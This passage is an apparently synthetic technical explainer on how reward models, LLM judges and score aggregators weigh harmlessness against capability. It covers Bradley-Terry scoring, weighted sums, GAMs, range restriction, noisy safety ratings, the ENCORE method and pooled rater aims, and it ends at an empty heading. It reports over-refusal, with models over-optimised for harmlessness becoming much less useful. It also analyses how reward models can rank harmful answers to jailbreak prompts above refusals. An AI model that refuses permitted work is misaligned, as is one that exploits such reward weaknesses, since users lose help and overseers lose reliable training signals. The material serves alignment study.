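# How learned reward and quality models weigh safety against capability

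## How several criteria become one score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates the quality of a language model's response with a single number. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and to choose among their answers. Capability criteria cover whether a response is relevant, correct and soundly reasoned, and whether it follows the user's instructions. Safety criteria cover harmlessness, protection of privacy and absence of social bias. Any score that combines both kinds implies an exchange rate between them, such as how much added relevance makes up for a given amount of harm. Sometimes a designer specifies this rate. More often, the reward model learns it from examples of responses that people or other language models preferred, and no one states it explicitly.

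### Reward models, judges and aggregators

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A language model writes two responses to one prompt, a person or a language model chooses between them, and training adjusts the reward model until the chosen responses tend to get the higher scores. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*). *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also counts language models that write out their verdict as text, and an implicit kind that derives the reward from the probabilities a language model assigns to responses. A comparison label records only which response was chosen, not why.

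An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to assess responses, and it needs no special training. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) sorts judges by whether they receive one response at a time, a pair, or a longer list. Many prompts also contain a rubric, a written list of what to look for. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives helpfulness, factual accuracy, relevance and clarity as typical entries. A rubric may list criteria without weights, leaving the judge to decide how much each one counts.

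An aggregator is a small model that combines the scores of several judges. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) uses ten judges, each with a rubric for one criterion such as truthfulness, conciseness or harmlessness. Its aggregator takes the ten scores and outputs one overall score, and is trained to minimize the squared difference between that score and a target rating. We can call any model fitted to predict an overall score or verdict a "quality model", including aggregators and reward models.

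The scores have several uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward responses with higher scores. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Developers can also sample several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to use as new training data. Judges' scores can guide a router, which sends each query to the language model expected to answer it best. Leaderboards use scores to rank whole systems, as in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to score legal reasoning in German law. A poor exchange rate puts systems in the wrong order on a leaderboard, while in reinforcement learning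 it changes how a system behaves.

### From scores to choices, and from criteria to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of preferences, connects scores to choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B. The chance that a labeller prefers A is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The probability that response A beats response B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training minimises the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all labelled pairs, so confident mistakes raise this average the most. Adding ten points to every response's score changes no probability, because the differences stay the same.

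Criteria enter with an assumption about r. The simplest assumption is a weighted sum,

r = Σ wₖcₖ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

where each c is the response's score on one criterion and each w is the weight of that criterion. A's lead over B is then the sum of its weighted leads on the separate criteria, and a criterion on which the two responses tie drops out. The table below applies two sets of weights to invented scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

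| | Relevance | Reasoning | Harmlessness | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Response B | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The winner changes even though the responses and their scores on each criterion stay the same. If relevance and reasoning split the remaining weight equally, the switch happens when harmlessness has a weight of about 0.29. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals gives A a 69% chance of winning under the first set of weights and 29% under the second.

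Most reward models map text directly to a number, and the weighted sum is an analyst's approximation of what they do. ArmoRM, presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), is an exception. It predicts 19 separate ratings of a response and adds them up with explicit coefficients.

A weighted sum also assumes that every point on a criterion is worth the same. For harmlessness this is doubtful: the step from detailed criminal instructions to merely careless advice may matter far more than the step from a good answer to a slightly more tactful one. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced a form of regression that drops this assumption. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each product with a smooth curve:

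r = f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + f₃(c₃) + …

One of the two aggregators that Sprejer and colleagues train is a generalized additive model (GAM) with one curve per judge. An analyst can plot each curve to see where on the scale a criterion affects the combined score. But the model adds the curves independently, so without further terms it cannot give harmlessness more weight when relevance is high or for certain kinds of prompt.

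### Four things that go by the name of weight

Claims about how much a model "weighs" safety can refer to four different quantities, and they need not agree.

Designers' weights are numbers that someone chose, such as the percentages that the *BenGER* rubric assigns to its dimensions. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) study the same practice in indices of human development and university quality, and interpret the ratio of two such weights as a rate of substitution. With the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the table above, a response that loses one point of relevance needs two more points of harmlessness to keep the same score.

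When nobody chose the weights, an analyst can estimate them by collecting scores on each criterion along with overall verdicts, then fitting the coefficients that best predict the verdicts from the scores. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for LLM judges in *JudgeProfile*. They ask a judge which of two responses is clearer, more correct and so on, ask it separately which is better overall, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the overall choice from the other answers. They caution that such weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation". The coefficients also depend on the data, so a criterion that hardly varies, or that raters score noisily, can get a small coefficient even if it is important.

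A variance share, unlike a weight, measures how much of the spread in overall scores goes with one criterion in a given dataset. Paruolo and colleagues show how far the two can differ with the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each weighted one third and scaled to have the same variance. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. The squared correlation with the final index is then 0.657 for teaching and for administration, but 0.227 for publications. (The three figures add up to more than one because teaching and administration overlap.) If relevance and reasoning were correlated in the same way and harmlessness varied independently, harmlessness would explain about a third as much of the variation in the overall score as either of them, despite having the same weight. In *BenGER*, seven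 dimensions hold 90 of the 100 points, and ranking the systems on those seven alone gives exactly the same order as the full rubric on both sets of case problems, so the other 10 points have no effect on the ranking.

The last quantity, partial dependence, is a curve. To compute it for harmlessness, an analyst sets harmlessness to 1 for every response in the data, leaves the other criteria at their observed values and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this at 2, 3 and so on. For a weighted sum, the result is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. For a GAM, it is the curve the model fitted for that criterion, shifted by a constant. The method works for any model, including an opaque one, but the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* warns of two problems. If a criterion raises the prediction for half the data and lowers it for the other half, the average can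 be flat, making the criterion seem irrelevant. If criteria are correlated, the method averages over combinations that rarely occur, such as a perfectly harmless response with all the other scores of a dangerous one.

### When safety and capability conflict

On most everyday prompts, the relative weights of safety and capability don't affect which answer wins. Two answers to an algebra question are usually both harmless, so the one with better algebra wins as long as capability has some positive weight. On other prompts, safety and capability favor the same answer. In the rubrics of Sprejer and colleagues, false medical claims that could hurt someone belong in the lowest band for truthfulness, and dangerous medical advice belongs in the lowest band for harmlessness, so one bad answer can land in the lowest band for both. A model that scored only truthfulness would also reject that answer,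 and would look safe even though it ignored harmlessness.

The weights decide which of two responses scores higher only when one is better on capability and the other on safety. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of two responses to the question "How to become a serial killer". One is more helpful because it is more complete and better structured, while the other is less harmful. The method therefore has annotators rank responses separately on helpfulness and harmlessness instead of giving one overall preference.

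Reward models trained on ordinary comparisons can strongly favour safety when it conflicts with helpfulness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. In one comparison, a user asked for a singer's home address, and the labeller preferred a flat refusal to a response that supplied an address. The ten models scored the refusal higher by 9.16 points on average, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a near-certain preference for the refusal. The average gap was 0.0027 for two almost interchangeable replies about a running routine.

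The exchange rate between criteria in a single privacy case is weak evidence of the rate on other prompts, and there is no reason one rate should suit them all. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that safety needs a large coefficient on prompts that easily draw unsafe responses and matters less for help with a maths problem, so ArmoRM computes its coefficients separately for each prompt. In a weighted sum, enough relevance can offset any amount of harm. A stricter option is to rule out such trade-offs. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes, as a baseline, a "safe-first" rule for combining helpfulness and harmlessness labels: if both responses are harmless, the more helpful one wins, and otherwise the harmlessness label decides.

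The rate at which a model trades helpfulness against harmlessness often comes from the mix of its training data. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used one collection in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response, and another in which they wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful output and chose the less harmful response. Developers then trained one kind of model on both. The balance depends on how much of each collection goes into training, so nobody has to compare a unit of help with a unit of harm.

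### Refusing and being harmless

Counting refusals does not measure safety well, because other kinds of response can also be harmless. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) checked by hand 4,200 of the 42,000 responses that crowdworkers had chosen as more harmless in Anthropic's dataset. Some were refusals, some explained why the subject was harmful and gave advice, and some were nonsense, such as a string of punctuation or an echo of the user's question. The labels were relative, so a chosen response could still be harmful if the alternative was worse.

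A reward for harmlessness can teach a model to say very little. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early case of this at Anthropic. Some models had over-optimised for harmlessness, which made them much less useful, and had never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looks like. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

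Later work tries to write the distinction into the criterion. The harmlessness rubric of Sprejer and colleagues runs from 0 to 4 and places long-winded or confusing refusals between 2.0 and 2.9, below responses that meet safety standards. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards help, including indirect help such as a safe alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers its wording toward explanation and constructive suggestions. The distinction affects how to interpret a fitted weight. A model that gives curt refusals low scores may be penalising unhelpfulness, and may still penalise harm heavily. High scores for refusals may reflect a response to stock phrases of apology.

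### The question for a fitted model

Agreement with human choices is not enough to show that a model fitted to overall quality keeps safety in its score. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between two answers and also rated both for harmlessness. Over 5,162 votes, the chosen answer was strictly worse on harmlessness, by the same clinician's rating, in 4.0% of cases and no better in 46.0%. By subtraction, the two answers tied in about 42% of the votes, which therefore carry no direct information about the weight of harmlessness. In the remaining 54%, the clinician chose the safer answer, but that answer may also have been the more accurate one, in which case a model that ignored harmlessness entirely could have predicted the same choice.

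## Why a fitted model can give safety a small weight

A fitted model can give safety a small weight even though its raters care about harm. One reason is ties on harmlessness, like those in *Preferred, Not Safer*. Other possible reasons are noisy safety ratings, overlap between safety and other criteria, and a target score that never covered safety. Harm may also act as a veto, which a weighted sum cannot represent, or the labels may come from raters with different aims. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, adding harmful responses to the data helps with ties but does nothing if the raters' instructions left safety out.

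An invented example gives an idea of the size of these effects. Raters give each response an overall score

y = q + 3s + noise

where q is the quality of the response apart from safety, with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is −1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Being harmful costs a response three points, or three standard deviations of q, so these raters take harm seriously. Let q and s be independent, and let the noise also have variance 1. The table compares two datasets of 1,000 responses that differ only in how many of the responses are harmful. "Systematic variance" is the part of the variance in y that comes from q and s and not from the noise.

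| | 1% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of s | 0.0099 | 0.16 |
| Safety's share of the systematic variance | 8% | 59% |
| Average fitted coefficient of s, exact ratings | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard error of that coefficient | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Average fitted coefficient of s, ratings with error variance 0.02 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

### Range restriction

If a share p of the responses is harmful, s has variance p(1 − p), so the term 3s adds 9p(1 − p) to the variance of y, and quality adds 1. Safety accounts for 8% of the variance (0.089 of 1.089) when 1% of responses are harmful, and 59% (1.44 of 2.44) when 20% are. The raters deduct the same three points for harm in both datasets, so the 8% is a poor measure of how much they care about it.

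Statisticians call this problem range restriction. It makes the estimated coefficient less certain but, with exact ratings, does not bias it, and the estimates average 3 in both datasets. The 1% dataset has about ten harmful responses, so its standard error is four times as large. Many fitting methods also penalise large coefficients to prevent overfitting. A penalty of fixed strength shrinks a criterion's coefficient much more if the criterion hardly varies than if it varies a lot.

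The effect of safety is hard to detect in comparison data for the same reason. If an analyst pairs responses at random, only about 2% of the pairs from the 1% dataset contain one harmful and one harmless response, against 32% from the 20% dataset. If q is normally distributed and we ignore noise, a model that always chose the response with the higher q, regardless of safety, would agree with the raters on 99% of pairs in the 1% dataset and about 85% in the 20% dataset. Learning about harm can therefore raise accuracy on the 1% dataset by only one percentage point, and a model that ignored safety would score almost as well on a test with similar data.

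Real evaluations can look like the 1% dataset. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of LLM judges, reports nearly identical safety scores for most of the models it compares. Capability criteria can have the same problem. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds that the correlation between LLM judges and humans varies by criterion, and attributes part of the variation to very lopsided ratings on criteria such as conciseness and logical robustness.

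When the range of safety ratings is restricted, most of them have the same value and the confidence interval around safety's weight is wide. Adding harmful responses narrows the interval and raises the share of variance that safety explains, while the coefficient stays roughly the same.

### Noisy safety ratings

Suppose now that the analyst has only an imperfect rating of safety, s + e, where e is a random error with variance v. The average fitted coefficient becomes

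3 × Var(s) / [Var(s) + v]

The fraction is the reliability of the rating, the proportion of its variance that comes from real differences in safety. With v = 0.02, the reliability is 0.0099/0.0299, or 0.33, in the 1% dataset and 0.16/0.18, or 0.89, in the 20% dataset, so the coefficients are about 1.0 and 2.7. The errors have the same variance in both datasets, but in the 1% dataset they account for two-thirds of the variance in the ratings.

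These ratings are quite good. The error has a standard deviation of 0.14, a seventh of the distance between harmful and harmless, so a plot would show two separate groups. If the error is normally distributed and the analyst replaces the ratings with a yes-or-no variable split at −0.5, the coefficient in the 1% dataset returns to about 2.9. When harm varies by degree, no cutoff separates the responses this clearly, and collecting more ratings works better. Averaging four independent ratings of each response reduces the error variance to 0.005, which raises the coefficient from 1.0 to 2.0. If the safety weight grows when the same responses each get more ratings, that is a sign of noise in the ratings.

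Safety seems harder to rate consistently than more visible properties. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares several judges in several languages. The judges agreed relatively well on whether a response to a prompt about violence was a refusal, and substantially less on whether a response was safe or culturally sensitive. Judges may disagree because of random error or because one applies a stricter standard than another, and mixing their ratings adds variance in both cases.

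### ENCORE and rules with high entropy

One method reduces the weight of such criteria on purpose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, present ENCORE, which combines ratings on several safety rules into one reward and gives less weight to rules whose ratings are widely scattered. They measure the scatter by entropy,

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the share of responses that receive the rating x. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating, and it is highest if all ratings are equally common.

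Li and colleagues combined two public preference datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into about 70,000 pairs of responses, each marked with the response a person preferred. With help from GPT-4, they picked ten safety rules from a pool of 100, on subjects such as privacy, discrimination and violence. The language model Llama 3 70B rated every response from 0 to 1 on each rule. For each rule, Li and colleagues then calculated the entropy of the ratings and the rule's accuracy, which is how often the preferred response had the higher rating.

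Across the ten rules, entropy and accuracy correlated at −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the combined data. With a smaller rating model and a larger version of HH-RLHF, the correlation was −0.94 for ten rules and −0.89 for twenty. An entropy estimate based on smoothed distributions gave weaker correlations, between −0.66 and −0.93. All the correlations are negative, but each is calculated from only ten or twenty rules, and the same ten rules appear in all of them.

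Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the low weights. For a pair of responses A and B, let Δₖ be A's rating minus B's on rule k, and let z be +1 if people chose A and −1 if they chose B. A's combined lead is G = Σ wₖΔₖ, and the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is log(1 + exp(−zG)). Training changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the total loss L,

∂L/∂wₖ = Σ −zΔₖ / [1 + exp(zG)]

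where the sum runs over all pairs. The factor that multiplies Δₖ is never larger than 1 in size. While wₖ is close to zero, this factor depends only on the human choice and on the other rules. If Δₖ is unrelated to both and averages zero, its positive and negative terms cancel, the derivative is close to zero, and a weight that starts near zero stays there. (The loss is convex in the weights, so training to convergence should lead to the same place from any starting point.) Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, the conference version of the paper, add that the same cancellation weakens the pull on any rule with a large noisy component.

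The derivation is sound for a rule whose ratings are unrelated to the human choice. But to extend it to entropy, Li and colleagues assume that evenly spread ratings amount to random guessing, which does not follow. Entropy describes how ratings are distributed over all responses and doesn't measure which response in a pair is rated higher. A rule whose ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 has maximum entropy, yet it is perfectly accurate if people always choose the response with the higher rating. A rule that gives every response a 1 has zero entropy and cannot predict any choice. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely from a capable judge and suggest that they might reflect justified confidence that every response meets the criterion, which may be true, but the rule would still cancel out of every comparison.

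Entropy also changes with the data. ENCORE sets each weight in proportion to exp(−H/2). In the invented example, exact ratings of s have an entropy of 0.06 in the 1% dataset and 0.50 in the 20% dataset, using natural logarithms. Relative to a rule whose entropy stays the same, safety would get about 25% more weight in the 1% dataset, where it varies less. The formula also lowers the weight of high-entropy rules much less than the theorem does. On a scale with eleven steps, a rule with maximum entropy keeps about 30% of the weight of a constant rule.

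Whether a noisy rule should get a low weight depends on what the weight is for. In the 1% dataset, noise cuts the fitted coefficient from 3 to 1, even though the raters still deduct three points for harm. A coefficient of 1 is better for predicting overall scores from those noisy ratings. But a developer who wants to estimate how much harm matters to the raters, or to set a penalty in a reward meant to discourage harm, needs better ratings, because 1 is too small for either purpose.

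Li and colleagues single out one rule for its high entropy. It is titled "Non-Encouragement of Violence", but the rating model's instruction is "The response should condemn violence." A good recipe is safe but doesn't condemn violence, so a judge has no obvious way to rate it. By contrast, the rule on sexual content requires only that a response not promote harassment or exploitation, which any recipe satisfies. The scattered ratings on the violence rule may come from its wording, and rewriting it would make more sense than caring less about violence.

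Li and colleagues tested ENCORE on the safety tasks of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses. All the reward models in the table below use the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. "Do Not Answer" contains requests that a model should refuse, and "Should respond" contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the other three tasks, most of these methods scored 97% or more.

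| Method | Do Not Answer | Should respond | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 91.9% | 72.4% | 88.5% |
| Weights from a trained gating network | 77.2% | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| Equal weights | 79.4% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| Random weights | 81.6% | 65.3% | 84.2% |
| Single-score Bradley-Terry model, started from an existing reward model | 80.8% | 60.0% | 82.7% |
| Single-score Bradley-Terry model | 84.5% | 13.6% | 66.6% |

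ENCORE outperforms equal weights by three percentage points, mostly because of Do Not Answer. With a second base model, the reported averages are 83.1% for ENCORE and 77.7% for equal weights. However, ENCORE's five task scores with that model are identical to those of a simplified variant on the first base model, whose average is reported as 87.3%. At least one of the two rows must contain an error, so the size of the second gain is uncertain. The results on the first base model suggest that entropy weights predict the benchmark's labels somewhat better than equal weights do, but they do not test whether the rules with low weights matter less.

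### Overlapping criteria

Harmful responses are often poor in other ways. Suppose q and s have a correlation of 0.5 in the 20% dataset. If the analyst leaves safety out of the regression, the coefficient of q rises from 1.0 to 1.6, because it then includes part of the penalty on harm. If the regression includes exact ratings of both criteria, the coefficients return to 1 and 3, and the only drawback of the overlap is that the standard error for safety is about 15% larger.

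Noise in the safety ratings makes the overlap between quality and safety more damaging. Suppose the ratings have an error variance of 0.16, equal to the variance of s. If q and s are independent, the coefficients are 1.0 for quality and 1.5 for safety. If they correlate at 0.5, the coefficients are 1.34 for quality and 1.29 for safety, so safety appears to count slightly less per point than quality when it truly counts three times as much. A criterion with consistent ratings can be credited with some of the effect of a related criterion with noisy ratings. Refusal and safety are a likely case, because judges agree more on refusal than on safety, and refusing a dangerous request is usually safe. A regression that includes both could credit refusal with some of the weight that raters give to safety.

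Raters can also create overlap through a halo effect, in which their general impression of a piece of work influences their scores for its separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, measures the correlation that remains between a judge's scores on different traits after allowing for real differences between the essays. This correlation averaged 0.264 across twelve LLM judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. It was 0.26 for one group of trained human raters and clearly lower for another, and the audit doesn't settle whether LLM judges have a stronger halo than people. The halo matters for a fitted weight either way, because it makes a safety rating partly a second rating of general quality.

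A common precaution is to have judges assess each criterion separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main runs. This can reduce the halo effect but not the real correlation between harm and poor quality. To deal with that correlation, the analyst needs conflict pairs, in which one response is better on capability and the other on safety. The usual sign of overlap between criteria is a safety weight that changes sharply when another criterion is added to or removed from the regression, while prediction accuracy hardly changes.

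### A target that never measured safety

A regression can recover a weight for safety only if safety affects the overall score. If the raters' instructions leave out safety, the score in the invented example becomes y = q + noise, so the true coefficient of s is zero no matter how many harmful responses the data contain or how precise the safety ratings are.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a large public dataset, comes close to this case. It contains 63,967 instructions, each answered by four language models drawn from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not on harmlessness. It also gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10, using a prompt that named the same four criteria. An accurate and candid answer to a harmful request could therefore earn top marks for instruction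 following, truthfulness and honesty.

UltraFeedback has no safety criterion, and its choice of instructions also limits how much the responses vary in safety, a problem known as range restriction. Cui and colleagues say they intentionally added no safety-oriented conversations, and they warn that models aligned with the data may still show toxic or unethical behaviour under adversarial prompts. Their reward model, UltraRM, learned from 749,702 comparisons, of which 340,025 came from UltraFeedback. For those, the main version of the model uses the plain average of the four scores as its target. The rest came from community votes on posts, comparisons of summaries, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Raters for these sources were not asked to choose the less harmful response.

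Safety can still enter such a model indirectly, for instance if GPT-4 gives a toxic answer a low score for helpfulness. A chatbot that Cui and colleagues trained with UltraRM scored higher than GPT-3.5 on questions about toxicity and ethics, with GPT-4 as the judge. This indirect weight depends on how consistently harmful answers score low on the four criteria, and it may disappear on prompts where the harmful answer is also the most helpful.

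The rating instructions, which are often public, are the most direct evidence for this mechanism. Another sign is a safety weight that stays near zero in pairs where safety and capability conflict, even though the data include many harmful responses and repeated safety ratings. If new raters score the same responses under instructions that mention safety and the weight rises, the old instructions caused the small weight.

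### Harm as a veto

So far, the raters have deducted three points from every harmful response. Suppose instead that they score every harmful response −3 and score the others by quality alone. An excellent response now loses more by being harmful than a poor one does. A weighted sum cannot represent this because it deducts the same amount from both.

A large safety coefficient does not guarantee that a model ranks conflict pairs correctly. In the 20% dataset, with q and s independent again, the best-fitting weighted sum is 0.8q + 3s, so the safety coefficient is still 3. The raters score a harmful response of high quality (q = 2) at −3 and a harmless one of low quality (q = −2) at −2, so they prefer the harmless response. The weighted sum scores the same responses at −1.4 and −1.6, which ranks the harmful one higher.

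The weighted sum scores high-quality harmful responses too high and low-quality harmful responses too low. Adding the product of q and s to the regression removes both errors, because y = q + 3s + qs describes these raters exactly. A GAM without such a term makes the same errors. A safe-first rule avoids them because it never lets quality offset harm.

A fitted model can also give safety a small weight when harmlessness has a graded scale and raters care only about the lowest part of it. The true curve is then flat over most of the scale and drops steeply at the bottom. A straight line fitted to mostly harmless responses will have a small slope, and a GAM can follow the drop only if the data contain enough responses there. With noise of variance 1, the average of ten scores has a standard error of 0.32, against 0.03 for the average of 1,000, so bumps and reversals at the harmful end of a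 fitted curve, where responses are few, can be chance. Some fitted aggregators produce a safety curve that looks flat throughout, which may be accurate for ordinary responses but nearly uninformative about dangerous ones. Refitting the model on random resamples of the data helps to distinguish a real drop, which should appear in most of the refits, from a chance bump, which should not.

### Raters with different aims

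Preference data often mix labels from people with different values or instructions, whereas the previous mechanisms assume that all raters want the same thing. The reward model's input does not show who gave each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not in the model's input. One of their examples is HH-RLHF. When a model is trained on both its helpfulness and its harmlessness comparisons, the input does not show which question the rater was answering.

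Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such a mixture ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that a response beats the other responses, over all kinds of rater. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. At the minimum of the loss, the number of wins the model predicts for a response must equal the number it actually gets, apart from a small correction for regularisation. A response's predicted wins rise with its score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

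The Borda count reflects how often a response wins but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the response's percentile rank for each kind of rater, averaged over the kinds. If raters concerned with safety rank a response at the bottom, it counts the same whether it is rude or catastrophic. In the table's invented example, 60% of the labels come from raters who consider only helpfulness and 40% from raters who consider only harmlessness.

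| Response | Value to helpfulness raters | Value to harmlessness raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful answer | 1 | −10 | −3.4 | 0.6 |
| Vague, partly harmful answer | 0.5 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The average value ranks the refusal first and the detailed harmful answer last, while the Borda count reverses that order. Replacing the −10 with −1,000 would not change the Borda counts. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the loss of rare but important preferences among the expected failures of this kind of aggregation.

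Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the Borda count ranks responses by their average value if the variation caused by hidden context follows the same distribution for every response. This is unlikely to hold for safety, because a refusal to help with homework annoys everyone, whereas detailed instructions for a crime please one kind of rater and alarm the other. They also prove that, without knowing the context, no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

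Two later papers qualify the result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF follows the majority in each pair if a single evaluator labels each comparison. In the table above, following the majority would still favor the detailed harmful answer, which beats both alternatives by 60% to 40%.

The qualification in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) matters more. It assumes that people choose with some randomness and are more consistent when the difference in value is larger, so that the strength of a preference does affect how often a response wins. The paper then limits how far the Borda winner can fall short. The highest possible average value is at most

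[(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))]²

times that of the Borda winner, where β measures how closely choices follow values. The bound is about 1.2 for β = 1 and 6.4 for β = 5. Pooling is therefore most dangerous when raters apply their own criterion strictly, as instructions to judge only helpfulness or only harmlessness encourage them to do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on HH-RLHF with three reward models: one trained on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then collected pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, they agreed with the human choice in 72.6%,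 49.5% and 68.2% of cases, respectively. The combined model's error rate on the jailbreak pairs, despite its training on harmlessness comparisons, fits the theory, but some of the errors may come from the difference between jailbreak prompts and the training data rather than from the pooling.

Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The range is wider where labels conflict. The statistic r² is the proportion of the variation in scores that the response explains, and the rest is attributed to hidden context. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. An analyst who suspects that a dataset mixes different aims can look for a similar drop in r² when the data are combined, or can fit the safety weight separately for each group of raters if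 the data record who they were.

Developers can also use the predicted range to make a reward model more cautious. One jailbreak prompt asks for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The new method gives the harmful article a higher average score than the refusal but also a wider range, so the refusal ranks higher if the developer compares the low ends of the two ranges. Another version of the method ranked the harmful response higher in 32.1% of jailbreak pairs when it used the average, but in only 13.4% when it used the lowest 1% of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, two points below that of the standard combined model.

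## Models fitted to combine judges' scores

If an aggregator is a GAM, its fitted curves should make a weak response to safety easy to see. José Faustino, Eitan Sprejer, Fernando Avalos and Augusto Bernardi built a GAM aggregator and reported that it responded weakly to safety. They began the work at a 48-hour hackathon hosted by Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, and the company Martian. Faustino described the first version in July 2025 in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Sprejer and colleagues wrote up a revised version in October 2025 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The two versions use different samples, judges and raters, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

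| | Forum post | Workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from UltraFeedback | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Simulated raters | 8 personas | 14 personas |
| Judges concerned with safety | Harmlessness, privacy, bias | Harmlessness, including privacy |
| R², neural network | 0.57 | 0.578 |
| R², GAM | 0.56 | 0.575 |
| R², plain mean of the ten judges | 0.24 | 0.498 |
| Evidence on single criteria | Partial-dependence curves | Importance ranking |

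R² is the proportion of the variance in the overall scores that the predictions account for.

The team wanted to combine judges' scores for a router that chooses among many small specialised models. Faustino argues that several judges are harder to game than one, but that the method of combining their scores matters. If the system took the highest score, a single faulty judge could get an unsafe answer approved. An aggregator that gives harmlessness almost no weight has a similar flaw, because a very low harmlessness score would barely change the total.

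### The curves in the forum post

The team took 10,000 prompt-answer pairs from UltraFeedback and ignored the ratings that come with them. Instead of human raters, they used the language model Llama 3.1 405B, which gave each answer an overall score while playing one of eight personas with different tastes, picked at random. Ten LLM judges scored the same answers from 0 to 4. The team then trained a generalized additive model (GAM) and a small neural network to predict the persona's score from the ten judges' scores. The GAM's predictions were off by 1.36 points on average, compared with 1.83 for the plain mean of the judges' scores.

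In a section of Faustino's post, Avalos plotted partial-dependence curves for seven of the judges. The predicted score rises steadily with relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style. The curves for harmlessness, privacy and bias are flat or go up and down. Avalos concludes that the model gives the safety scores either no weight or inconsistent weight, and that it tends to weight performance above safety.

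Partial dependence reproduces a GAM's fitted curves, so the plotting method did not make the curves flat. The fit can still average opposite effects. If some personas like a safety disclaimer and others find it tedious, the best single curve for both groups may be flat.

The oscillations are probably at least partly noise. In the workshop paper's search over model settings, the GAM predicted better with fewer pieces per curve and a stronger penalty on complexity. If the extra bends had reflected real preferences, removing them should have made the predictions worse. The search used the later dataset, so this is only indirect evidence about the curves in the forum post.

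### The ranking in the workshop paper

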